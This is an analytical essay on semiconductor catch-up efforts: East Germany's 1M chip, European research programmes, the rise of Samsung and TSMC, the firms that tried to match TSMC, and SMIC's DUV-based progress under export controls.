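In 1977, a report to East Germany's ruling party estimated that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. The gap threatened its income from machine tool exports, because Western customers increasingly expected the tools to come with modern electronics. East Germany responded with industrial espionage and spent billions on research, according to *On the way to world class*, which Marotz (2014) wrote for Berlin's DDR Museum.

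In February 1986 East Germany's Politburo ordered a 1-megabit memory chip. A research centre in Dresden designed it with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. Zeiss and another state company could not rely on Western suppliers, so they built much of the production equipment themselves, according to Jungle World, a German weekly. On 12 September 1988 they presented the chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. Employees had secretly swapped the original for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original, according to *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, the record of the chip at the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum.

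By then, Toshiba had been mass-producing a 1M chip for two years. East Germany had closed most of its nine-year gap if measured by dates alone, but it could make its chip only in small quantities, and each one would have cost about a hundred times as much as Toshiba's. Western companies were already working on the 4M chip. East Germany began trial production of its 1M chip in 1989, the year its government collapsed.

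This is probably the clearest example in chip history of why a working sample is a poor measure of catching up. A determined state can make a few copies of almost anything, but this country's machine tool factories needed thousands of chips at a price their customers would pay.

### Western Europe

Western Europe had rich companies, open markets and friendly relations with the leaders. In 1984 Philips of the Netherlands and Siemens of West Germany began the Megaproject, a joint memory programme with a budget of about €1 billion, according to Inventing Europe's *Mega-chipping Eindhoven*. Philips was to develop a 1-megabit SRAM, a faster and more expensive memory than DRAM, and Siemens a 4-megabit DRAM.

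Governments followed with a larger programme, JESSI, announced in 1989. It brought together Philips, Siemens, the Franco-Italian company SGS-Thomson, and other companies and institutes. Tech Monitor reported a budget of about $4 billion over eight years. In September 1990 Philips, then undergoing a drastic reorganisation, pulled out of the SRAM work. Physics Today's *JESSI Wounded but Not Mortally in Retreat of Philips from SRAMs* gives Siemens a market share of about 5 per cent. JESSI ran until its scheduled end in 1996 but did not put Europe at the front of chip manufacturing.

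These companies could form partnerships with foreign chipmakers. Siemens signed manufacturing and marketing agreements with IBM, and JESSI's board said it would welcome IBM's European units. Siemens later joined IBM and Toshiba in a $1 billion project to develop a 256M DRAM, which The Independent's *Siemens in dollars 1bn computer project* called the largest deal of its kind. Access had limits, since the Americans wanted to keep their research consortium, Sematech, for American companies. Even so, Siemens had better partners than Samsung did ten years earlier.

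Whether Europe had enough money is less clear. JESSI's budget was about $500 million a year, and CORDIS, the European Union's record of research projects, describes the program as an effort to strengthen the whole electronics industry, from chips to finished systems. Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM alone between 1988 and 1991, and over $1.1 billion a year between 1993 and 2000. The figures aren't directly comparable, because JESSI funded research, Samsung's money went largely into factories, and European companies also had their own investment budgets. But they suggest that Europe spread a research budget across many companies and products, while Samsung kept adding DRAM production capacity.

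Europe did reach the frontier in lithography machines, through ASML, which had worked with Philips on producing the Megaproject's wafers.

### Was foreign technology decisive?

Goldberg and colleagues found that no country outside the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and Japan, Korea and Taiwan all fit that pattern. Their governments subsidised and protected the industry, but they also worked hard to acquire technology from abroad and spread it among local companies. The economists find it difficult to imagine any of the three doing as well without that technology.

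The two communist cases are weak evidence that an embargo prevents catching up, even though both faced one and both failed. Neither was fully cut off, as the smuggled machines show, and both would probably have struggled even with complete access, as the Yerevan factory did. Both also had central planning, so we can't tell how much damage the embargo did by itself. A clean test would require a country that had competitive companies and demanding customers and then lost most of its access. None of the six qualifies, though China under today's export controls comes closest.

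Every country that caught up had access, but Europe shows that access doesn't guarantee success. The type of access may also matter. Unlike a stolen machine, a licence or an alliance brings engineers who can explain why a process fails, and the arrangement can continue into the next generation. The CIA thought that buying a complete factory would narrow a Soviet gap "at least temporarily". Such a gap tends to reopen when a follower gets a product but not the ability to develop the next one.

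The countries that caught up also became very good at volume production. Shin considers this more important in memory than the ability to develop new chips. Toshiba had a sample 16M DRAM in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's was much faster. But Samsung reached mass production first and took the market. Samsung had put design and production on the same site and had manufacturing engineers work on each chip from the start, so they caught many faults before production began.

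This fits the learning curve, which partly resets with each generation of chips. A follower can catch up by building a large factory early in a new generation, but it needs buyers for the output. Korea found them abroad, while Japan first found them at home. The Soviet Union and East Germany could not compete for buyers, so they lacked the production volume and customer complaints they needed to learn to make better chips.

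### Windows of opportunity

The economists Keun Lee and Franco Malerba argue more generally that industry leadership changes when a "window of opportunity" opens and latecomers respond to it better than the leaders do. A window can be a new technology, a change in demand such as a slump, or a change in policy. Leaders often respond badly because they have more to lose. Lee told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that leaders can lose their position when they ignore new technologies or avoid risks.

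Samsung's rise had all three. By the late 1980s, memory chips had run out of flat space, so makers had to choose between digging trenches into the silicon and stacking storage cells on top of it. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose trenches, but their yields fell and they had to switch. Samsung chose stacking from the start. It also moved early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, which only IBM had done before. By Samsung's figures, an 8-inch factory cost 1.4 times as much per wafer and produced 1.8 times as much, so the investment per chip fell by about 22 per cent.

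The chip market was in recession at the time, and equipment makers offered discounts to companies that would try their new machines. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much per wafer, which made the saving about a third. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* finds the same pattern in both changes of leadership. American companies cut investment in the downturns of the 1970s while Japanese companies kept building, and Samsung passed the Japanese during the downturn of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

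American trade policy accidentally helped Korean companies catch up. In 1986, to protect American companies from cheap Japanese memory, the United States made an agreement with Japan that in effect set a minimum price for DRAM. Prices stopped falling for about three years. Japanese companies made an extra $3 billion to $4 billion, and Korean companies, which had been losing money on new factories, could now recover some of their losses, which gave them the time they needed.

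The account fits Samsung well, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. It requires both that a window open and that a company respond well, so it can explain almost any result. Hitachi also chose stacking but led the market only briefly, and every chipmaker faced the same recession. Shin thinks Samsung's choices mattered more than the windows, because it had already spent so much on DRAM that it could not pull out, while the Japanese leaders were moving money into products with better margins.

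The theory does less well on what happened next, which is a better test of it. The industry's move to 12-inch wafers was the same kind of opening that had helped Samsung, but Samsung was now the leader and took it first. It ran a pilot line from 1997, two to four years ahead of its competitors, and negotiated discounts as the first large buyer. With these discounts, its investment per chip fell by about 43 per cent, compared with 26 per cent at normal prices. Samsung also increased investment in 1998 while competitors were cutting theirs. When Shin wrote in 2015, it had led the memory industry for more than two decades.

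The history of memory chips therefore supports both sides of the argument about whether leads compound. Leadership changed twice in little more than a decade, which is hard to explain if a lead always grows. It stopped changing once a leader had the money and discipline to keep taking risks as a challenger would, and that leader's lead seems to have grown. Earlier leaders seem to have lost their leads when they became cautious.

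### Allies and rivals

Every country that reached the frontier in making chips was an American ally or partner. Besides affecting export licences, this meant that Korean students could train in America and bring home what they learned, that RCA could help a Taiwanese government laboratory, and that American customers would buy the resulting chips. Goldberg and colleagues think American policymakers and companies probably played a critical part. Antitrust policy encouraged American companies to share technology, and many were willing to do so anyway.

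The leaders did not want to be overtaken, even by allies. When American companies lost most of the DRAM business to Japan, Washington responded by managing trade through the 1986 agreement, but it did not try to cut Japan off from chipmaking technology. The three successes are evidence of what followers can do when the leader objects to their prices but still does business with them.

This makes the record less useful for judging a rival state. It is enough to reject the strong claim as a general rule, because Japan and Korea started behind and took the lead in memory, as Taiwan later did in manufacturing. No rival of the United States has done the same. But apart from China, whose attempt is unfinished, the rivals here are a planned economy and its satellite, and both had trouble making many simpler things. Their failure is weak evidence of what a richer and better-run rival could do, as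 are the successes of American allies if that rival had to manage without American help.

The lags in the table come from different dates and products, so they only roughly indicate how far each country had to go.

| Case | Lag | Method | Foreign technology | Money | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About one DRAM generation (3–4 years) in the mid-1970s | State-managed licensing, then two generations at once | American licences | $300 million in public money for the VLSI Project; companies invested 17.8% of sales, 1973–78 | Japanese electronics groups, then exports | Led memory from about 1980; lost the lead to Korea in the 1990s |
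| South Korea | About 5 years in 1984 (64K DRAM) | Public research and large private bets on memory | 22 alliances, 1983–85; imported machines | Samsung invested about 40% of its chip revenue, 1987–92 | Mostly foreign | Samsung led DRAM from 1992; Korea led memory from 1999 |
| Taiwan | Assembly only in the mid-1970s | Public pilot plant, spin-offs and contract manufacturing | RCA | State paid for early development | Foreign chip designers | TSMC founded in 1987; later passed Intel |
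| Soviet Union | 4–6 years in microprocessors and 3–5 in memory in 1985 | Adapted American designs | Embargo, partly evaded | About $1.4 billion a year for Western hardware and documents, all weapons industries | Mainly the military | Never caught up |
| East Germany | Up to 9 years in 1977 | Crash programme with home-built machines | Embargo, with espionage | Billions spent on research | Domestic machine builders | 1M sample in 1988; only small quantities |
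| Western Europe | No comparable figure | Joint research programmes | Partnerships with IBM and Toshiba | About €1 billion for the Megaproject and $4 billion for JESSI | Open market | Philips left SRAM in 1990; Siemens had about 5% of the market |

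## What happened to the firms that tried to match TSMC?

The companies that tried to match TSMC are a better test than the Soviet and East German failures of how far a follower gets when it can buy whatever it needs. They worked in market economies and could order ASML's best machines, but most of them still fell behind or gave up.

### How TSMC passed Intel

TSMC was itself a follower for about three decades, while Intel, which designed and made its own processors, had the most advanced manufacturing in the industry. TSMC made chips only for other companies, so its work was far more varied. According to its annual report, it made 10,436 products for 481 customers in 2018. ICLE argues that pooling so many orders keeps expensive machines busy and moves a foundry down the learning curve faster than a company that makes only its own chips.

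Apple mattered more than most other customers. Its operations chief, Jeff Williams, recalled that Apple wanted the newest technology in volumes normally available only with established technology. Such an order is frightening to accept, but it forces a foundry to get a lot of practice early in a node's life.

Intel had been ahead of TSMC but fell at least a year behind with its 10-nanometre node, which was roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre node. Intel had planned to ship 10-nanometre chips by late 2017, but by August 2018 it was shipping only small volumes. It had delayed mass production twice, and was aiming for the second half of 2019, because yields were improving too slowly, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *gf puts 7nm on hold*. TSMC was already shipping its 7-nanometre chips and expected them to bring in more than 20 per cent of its wafer revenue by the end of 2018.

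The usual explanation is that Intel put off using the new EUV machines around 2014, while TSMC and Samsung spent heavily on preparing for them. ICLE quotes the view that poor management and a lack of technical expertise at the top of Intel were to blame, but adds that the decision was not unreasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

EUV can't fully explain TSMC's lead, though, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used DUV machines, with EUV planned for later. Both companies were therefore trying to print roughly equivalent circuits with the same generation of equipment, and TSMC got it to work in volume first. EUV probably did more to lengthen TSMC's lead than to create it.

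Intel's decades of experience and large profits did not protect it from its own mistake. Only a company close behind could take advantage, and TSMC already had a working process, money and waiting customers. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, stopped competing at the leading edge that same summer.

### Two companies that stopped

GlobalFoundries began in 2008, when the processor designer AMD spun off its factories. Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, owned GlobalFoundries and spent well over $20 billion on it in ten years (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*). The company gave up on its own 14-nanometre process and licensed Samsung's. In 2015 it bought IBM's chip business, including a large research team, and the combined team began work on a 7-nanometre process. By late 2017 GlobalFoundries was installing the first of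 two EUV machines.

On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries put the whole programme on hold. It said that fewer chip designers were moving to the newest nodes, and that the money would be better spent on improving its 14- and 12-nanometre processes (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Gary Patton, the chief technology officer, insisted that there was no technical problem. His claim deserves a little caution, because the company had promised early production runs for the start of 2018, yet by August it expected to receive customers' first finished designs only in the last quarter. Still, the process looked competitive on paper, and the company's finances were bad enough to explain the decision without a hidden technical fault.

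Jones (2018) reports in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained* that GlobalFoundries' operating loss grew from 8 per cent of revenue in 2016 to 27 per cent in 2017. The company needed another $3 billion to reach a capacity of 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and would have had to borrow half of it. Even that capacity would have been small, since the average foundry plant using the same size of wafer could process about 34,000 a month. Jones estimated that a plant limited to 15,000 would pay several hundred dollars more for each wafer.

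At $3 billion for 12,000 wafers a month, each wafer of monthly capacity cost $250,000. At that rate, competing at full scale, with 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, would have cost $10 billion to $12.5 billion. This is consistent with Shilov and Cutress's estimate that Mubadala would have had to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on another factory and another node or two. CDRinfo's *UMC and GLOBALFOUNDRIES Won't Develop 7nm Technology* (2018) reported that $2 billion to $4 billion would have been enough for the larger capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure of $3 billion for 12,000 wafers.

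When Tom Caulfield became chief executive of GlobalFoundries in March 2018, he visited customers and found that many had never intended to use its new 7-nanometre process. Others worried that the project would take resources from the older processes they relied on. The customers who did want 7 nanometres needed more wafers than GlobalFoundries could make, but there were too few of them to justify expanding. AMD, the company's largest customer, had designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC to make.

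It also couldn't make one good node and then stop, because a designer who moves to a new foundry wants to know what that foundry will offer in three years. Customers would have asked for 5 nanometres and then 3, so it had to decide whether to keep paying for new nodes indefinitely.

UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, had made the same choice a year earlier, in 2017. In Han and Shen's *A new chapter for UMC*, UMC co-president Jason Wang said that a company with about $5 billion in annual revenue could afford to develop new processes but not to build the factories for them. UMC spent about 9 per cent of its revenue on research, compared with TSMC's 6 to 8 per cent, but TSMC still spent far more in total because its revenue was much larger.

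The other co-president, SC Chien, traced the problem to the 130-nanometre node, where technical trouble delayed UMC's move to larger wafers by three years. UMC lost market share, which reduced its revenue and left it less to spend on the next node. Chien called this a "vicious circle". UMC got a 14-nanometre process into production in 2017, but it accounted for only 2 per cent of sales at the end of that year (Patterson 2018, *UMC Slashes Capex*). In 2018 UMC's capital spending was about $650 million, or 13 per cent of revenue by Wang's round figure, less than half the share that TSMC usually spent.

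These were sensible business decisions, though one of the forecasts behind them was probably too pessimistic. In Moore's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*, Patton expected about three quarters of the market to be at 12 nanometres or above in 2022. That year TSMC, by far the largest foundry, earned more than half its revenue from 7- and 5-nanometre chips, according to Wong and Plummer. Both companies survived, and UMC's factories ran at more than 90 per cent of capacity in the two years after its decision.

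The exits show that the expected profit was too low, not that the technology was out of reach. Mubadala was state-owned, but it wanted a return on its investment and had no particular need for 7-nanometre chips. A government that needed them might have kept paying.

### Samsung: early announcements, few customers

Samsung still competes with TSMC and, judging by its announcements, has sometimes been ahead. It adopted EUV early and announced the start of 3-nanometre production in mid-2022. TSMC's 3-nanometre process reached commercial scale in early 2023.

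But a firm can start production while making only a small number of chips, many of them faulty. ICLE reports that Samsung's first 3-nanometre yields were low. In the first quarter of 2025, TrendForce put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 67.6 per cent and Samsung's at 7.7 per cent. So Samsung was almost level with TSMC by announcement date, but TSMC's foundry sales that quarter were nearly nine times as large.

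Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, shows how much depends on customers. ICLE puts the estimated cost of the company's factories there at about $37 billion. In 2025 Samsung was ready to delay the investment because it had too few buyers, but a few weeks later a large order from Tesla made the investment worthwhile.

Samsung has led the memory industry since the 1990s, so it is surprising that it has struggled so much as a foundry. The most likely explanation is that foundry customers need more trust in their supplier than memory buyers do. Memory chips follow common specifications, and a computer maker can mix chips from different suppliers, so Samsung could win buyers by making more chips, sooner and more cheaply. A processor designer has to trust a foundry from the start, because it commits to one long before seeing any output. A foundry with low yields at one node can lose orders at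 the next, even if it has fixed the problem by then.

### Intel's attempt to return

Intel has been trying for about five years to make chips for other companies. Its main process for this, 18A, introduced a new transistor design and wiring that delivers power through the back of the wafer, two difficult changes to make at once. In May 2025 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said some customers had tried test chips and gone no further. PC Gamer's *Intel admits it doesn't have any 'significant' commitments from customers* quotes him as saying that committed volume was "not significant right now".

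Washington took a 10 per cent stake in Intel three months later, and Nvidia then invested $5 billion, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Neither investment came with a publicly announced order for 18A chips. A government can buy shares in a foundry more easily than it can get chip designers to trust that foundry with their most important products.

On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, finally announced the first outside customer for 18A, without disclosing its name or the size of the order. The contract is for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. That version entered risk production, which means small early runs to find defects, in June, so the customer's chips are not yet in volume production. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether the customer is new, because reports from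 October 2025 described Intel as already making an AI chip for Microsoft on 18A or 18A-P.

Intel is using its 18A process in volume production, but to make its own processors. BlueFin, a research firm cited in TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026), estimated in July that two sites were together making about 30,000 wafers a month. That is comparable to the output of one ordinary foundry plant, and 2.5 times what GlobalFoundries had hoped to reach with its $3 billion.

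It is harder to tell how well those factories work. In late 2025 Intel said that yields were improving by about 7 per cent a month, the industry's usual rate, but it didn't give the starting point. In March 2026 Zinsner said that some wafers yielded much better than others, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reports that Intel expected industry-standard yields only in 2027. In July BlueFin thought that 18A's defect density had probably fallen to about 0.1 per square centimetre, as good as a mature process. Also in July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a claim, attributed to the investment bank KeyBanc, of an 85 per cent yield and orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI. The claim had reached TechNews through social media and another website. In November Tan said that the yield was 70 per cent.

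These figures may not conflict, because yield depends on chip size. The implied defect density (D) can be calculated from each yield (Y) and chip area (A) with the simple formula Y = e^(−A×D).

| Chip area | Defects per cm² if yield is 70% | Defects per cm² if yield is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 cm² | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 4 cm² | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Tan's figure would be excellent for a chip of 4 cm², but for a chip of 1 cm² it would suggest that the process still needs a good deal of work. It also depends on how he counted chips that function but are too slow or use too much power, which some companies count as successes and others don't. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, points out that Tan didn't say which measure he was using. If he was counting only chips that met every target, 70 per cent could be compatible with BlueFin's estimate.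 KeyBanc's supposed list of customers looks weaker, because four months later Intel was announcing its first customer.

Intel's next process, 14A, is further from production. In August 2026 Zinsner said its defects were falling faster than those of any Intel node since 22 nanometres, which dates from the early 2010s. International Business Times' *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) notes that he was comparing the rate of improvement about two years before mass production, not the number of defects. BlueFin expects volume production for outside customers in 2029. Intel had earlier said it might cancel 14A if no major customer appeared.

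Winning a 14A customer would make Intel's finances worse at first, because the company would have to spend on 14A well before any revenue arrived. Intel's investor relations chief said this would probably delay the foundry's break-even past the end of 2027, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*.

Intel's best opening may be the high demand for TSMC's factories. The analyst Ben Bajarin told CNBC that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough capacity at TSMC for their own processors. That gives customers a reason to try Intel, which would gain some practice from their orders. But in October 2026 Tan acknowledged that Intel couldn't meet demand for its own server processors, so outside customers will compete with Intel's products for some of its factory space.

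### Rapidus

Rapidus is attempting something harder than Samsung or Intel. Founded in 2022 with Japanese government support, it licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM and set out to manufacture it without having made any earlier node. It showed working test transistors in 2025 and planned volume production for 2027. Japan was already far behind in processors when Rapidus was founded. In 2019 UMC's Chien thought the most advanced processes available in the country were probably those at a former Fujitsu plant his company had just bought, which worked mainly at 90, 65 and 45 nanometres.

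GlobalFoundries is a discouraging precedent for Rapidus. It too relied on IBM's research, and it had factories, customers and years of production experience that Rapidus lacks. IBM can teach Rapidus how to make a 2-nanometre transistor, but it sold its own chip business in 2015 and has no recent experience of making millions of working chips. Japan's government wants the factory for reasons besides profit, so it might support Rapidus through losses that GlobalFoundries' owner, Mubadala, refused to accept. Rapidus has bought a frontier design, but it won't have caught up until it produces chips in volume.

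### Why so few are left

In 2018, Semiconductor Engineering counted five companies competing at the 16-, 14- and 12-nanometre nodes (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC), but only three at 10 and 7 nanometres (TSMC, Samsung and Intel). Wong and Plummer named the same three below 10 nanometres in 2023. These counts depend on how companies name their nodes. EMSNow's *Wafer Capacity by Feature Size Shows Rapid Growth at <10nm* lists only Samsung and TSMC, apparently because Intel called its equivalent process 10 nanometres.

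The field shrank from five companies to three in a single step and has not shrunk since. Both companies that left were pure foundries, with no products of their own. Samsung and Intel each had another business to help pay for the factories, and Intel's processors could fill an 18A line before any outside customer signed up. Guaranteed demand appears to be a large part of how a follower survives while it learns, as it was for the Japanese electronics groups in the 1970s.

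High factory costs, the difficulty of learning to manufacture well, and a lack of customers all reduced the number of firms competing with TSMC, and each problem made the others worse. The cost of factories relative to expected orders best explains why some firms stopped trying to match TSMC. GlobalFoundries had the machines and a plausible process, and UMC could afford the research, but neither expected enough sales to pay for a full-sized plant. The difficulty of learning explains more about the firms that kept trying. Samsung and Intel had the money to build factories, but poor yields held both back.

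A state trying to catch up could remove some of these obstacles by paying for the plant, accepting years of losses and telling domestic companies to buy the chips. But these measures would not guarantee higher yields. Even Intel, an experienced leader with full access to equipment, spent years trying to raise yields on its 10-nanometre node.

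## How far has China's chipmaking got without the best machines?

TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, so a chipmaker can get at least that far without EUV. China's largest foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has now got slightly further, although ASML has never sold an EUV machine to anyone in China. SMIC's progress is therefore the best available evidence of how far a capable follower gets when the leaders try to keep it out.

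### From weak bargaining position to embargo

China supported its chip industry for decades before 2014, with modest results. Its policies resembled those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but Goldberg and colleagues think those three did better because, as American allies, they had better access to foreign technology. The economists also cite the political scientist John Minnich's explanation that China's home market was too small for its government to get foreign companies to share technology in return for access to customers there.

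In 2014 Beijing issued a national semiconductor policy and set up an investment fund for the industry, known as the Big Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A third round followed in 2024, aimed at gaps in chipmaking tools, design software and AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that China spends 3.6 times as much as the United States on chipmaking subsidies. Goldberg and colleagues, using older data, found that China's support was comparable to other countries' once they adjusted for market size. Both findings are uncertain because local governments pay much of the money and nobody publishes complete accounts.

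The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the Dutch have restricted them since 2019. That year Washington also barred American companies from dealing with Huawei without a licence. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, but it lost access to TSMC in late 2020. Washington imposed much broader controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists their aims as keeping China from buying advanced AI chips, from making its own with Western tools, and from building those tools with Western components.

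China still buys a lot of foreign equipment. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, point out that one of ASML's older DUV models can make 7-nanometre-class chips and that ASML could still ship it to China, even to some SMIC plants. Chinese companies could usually see new restrictions coming, so they stockpiled machines. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules six months late, or not at all. SMIC is therefore better off than Soviet chipmakers, who had to smuggle in most of their modern equipment.

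### How to print 7-nanometre chips with DUV

DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. In a single pass, a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart.

The most obvious solution is to expose the same layer more than once. The machine prints every second line, then the lines in between. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or the wires end up too close together.

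For its finest layers SMIC appears to use a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning, which gets four lines from each one the machine prints. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked this out by slicing up a Huawei phone processor and examining it under an electron microscope. For the fins, the thin upright strips of silicon in each transistor, the process goes roughly as follows:

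1. The DUV machine prints temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on their sides.
3. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the lines are now 64 nanometres apart.
4. It coats and etches again, using the walls as the new ridges, which leaves lines 32 nanometres apart.
5. It etches this pattern into the silicon, with further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

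An EUV machine could print much of this pattern directly. The extra work costs money because the factory needs more coating and etching machines and more masks, the stencils that carry the pattern. Each wafer also spends longer in the factory and may go through the same scanner repeatedly. A scanner that exposes a layer twice gets through about half as many wafers an hour.

It also lowers the yield. A factory can be very good at each step and still throw away a lot of chips. If each added step left 99 per cent of the chips undamaged, to use an invented figure, 30 added steps would leave only 74 per cent undamaged.

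TSMC's N6 process is a useful comparison because its transistors are about as dense as SMIC's. Ahmad and Wagner found that the wires in N6's lowest layer, which are about 40 nanometres apart, need only double patterning, while SMIC's need quadruple patterning.

### Is it 7 nanometres or 5?

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its newest accelerators, fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects this twofold gap to last through 2030, as SMIC moves to N+4 and N+5 and TSMC moves to 1.6- and 1.4-nanometre processes.

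Some people call SMIC's N+3 a 7-nanometre process and others call it a 5-nanometre one. By density, 7 is more accurate, since N+3 is about 5 per cent denser than N6, a late member of TSMC's 7-nanometre family, and about 18 per cent less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. It is also the third version of SMIC's own 7-nanometre technology. The case for 5 rests partly on N+3's finest wires, which are closer together than those in the processors Intel currently makes on 18A, where the spacing is 36 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked, since a chip's density also depends on the layers above those wires. The 5-nanometre label has spread anyway, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a description of SMIC's technology as "5-nanometer-like".

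The density figures slightly overstate SMIC's progress, because a chip also has to be fast and use little power. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, made on SMIC's N+3 process, performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work on 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better designs rather than manufacturing.

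The time lag looks worse than the ratio gap. SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2022, four years after TSMC. N+3 reached phones in late 2025 with a density between those of TSMC's 2018 and 2020 processes, which put the lag at five to seven years. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts it at about five. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, introduced in 2020. Epoch expects N+4 in Huawei's AI chips in late 2028, eight years later. Phones might get it a year earlier, but the lag would still have grown.

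China's lag in years can grow while the gap in chip density stays twofold, because the frontier has slowed. If a lag of five to seven years produces only a twofold gap, the density of the best chips is doubling every five to seven years, rather than every two as it once did.

### How many of the chips work?

SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes, and outside estimates are rough. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, reports yields "as low as 20 percent" on what it calls SMIC's 5-nanometre process, and costs 40 to 50 per cent higher than for TSMC's equivalent. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a CSIS estimate of 20 per cent for fully working chips on the older 7-nanometre process. It's suspicious that the same figure appears for two different processes, and one or both may be little more than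 a repeated guess.

The yield formula can be used to check whether 20 per cent is plausible. Huawei's main AI accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 6.65 cm² each. If a fifth of them work, the formula gives about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect density to smaller chips.

| Chip | Area of each die | Yield at 0.24 defects per cm² |
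|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone processor | 1.4 cm² | 71% |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 4 cm² | 38% |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 6.65 cm² | 20% |

The same factory can therefore have a very low yield on accelerators and a respectable one on phone chips. This fits the view in TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 works for phones but will give low yields on large data-centre chips. Huawei shrank the dies in its 2026 accelerator, probably for this reason. The table is still optimistic about the Ascend 950, because it assumes that N+3 has as few defects as the older process that made many of the 910C dies, and new processes usually have more defects at first.

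Low yields quickly raise the cost of each working chip. CSIS's sources said that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, the stage that joins the dies to their memory. Out of 100 dies, 20 work, which is enough for 10 accelerators, and 7 or 8 of those survive packaging. Without any defects, the 100 dies would have made 50 accelerators. The actual output is probably higher than 7 or 8, because Huawei can sell some chips with their faulty parts switched off.

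If AEI's estimate of 40 to 50 per cent in extra costs is per wafer, the gap per working chip is larger. If TSMC gets three times as many working chips from each wafer, for example, SMIC's chips would cost more than four times as much. A private foundry would probably have given up at that cost, but Beijing has reasons besides profit to want the chips.

Estimates of volume vary almost as much. TrendForce reports that, according to Nikkei's sources, China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips in early 2026 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Patel and colleagues had estimated that SMIC alone could process 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. The 20,000 figure is for output and the 45,000 figure is for capacity, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

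A second foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong on government orders. This should help Hua Hong avoid some expensive mistakes.

### The machine nobody else has built

SMIC could drop many of these extra steps if it had EUV machines. These machines are hard to build. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. According to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), each machine has more than 100,000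 parts, and if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the biggest bump would be less than a millimetre high.

ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips did not appear until 2019, after billions of euros in further spending.

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led lithography before ASML, also researched EUV but never sold a production machine. A common explanation is that in the late 1990s American officials let ASML join the EUV research of Intel and the US national laboratories but kept the Japanese companies out, for fear of helping strong competitors. Money also mattered, since ASML's biggest customers later helped pay for its research. Two experienced companies in a country friendly to the US failed to produce the kind of machine China is now trying to build, though they had to invent it, while China can copy an existing one.

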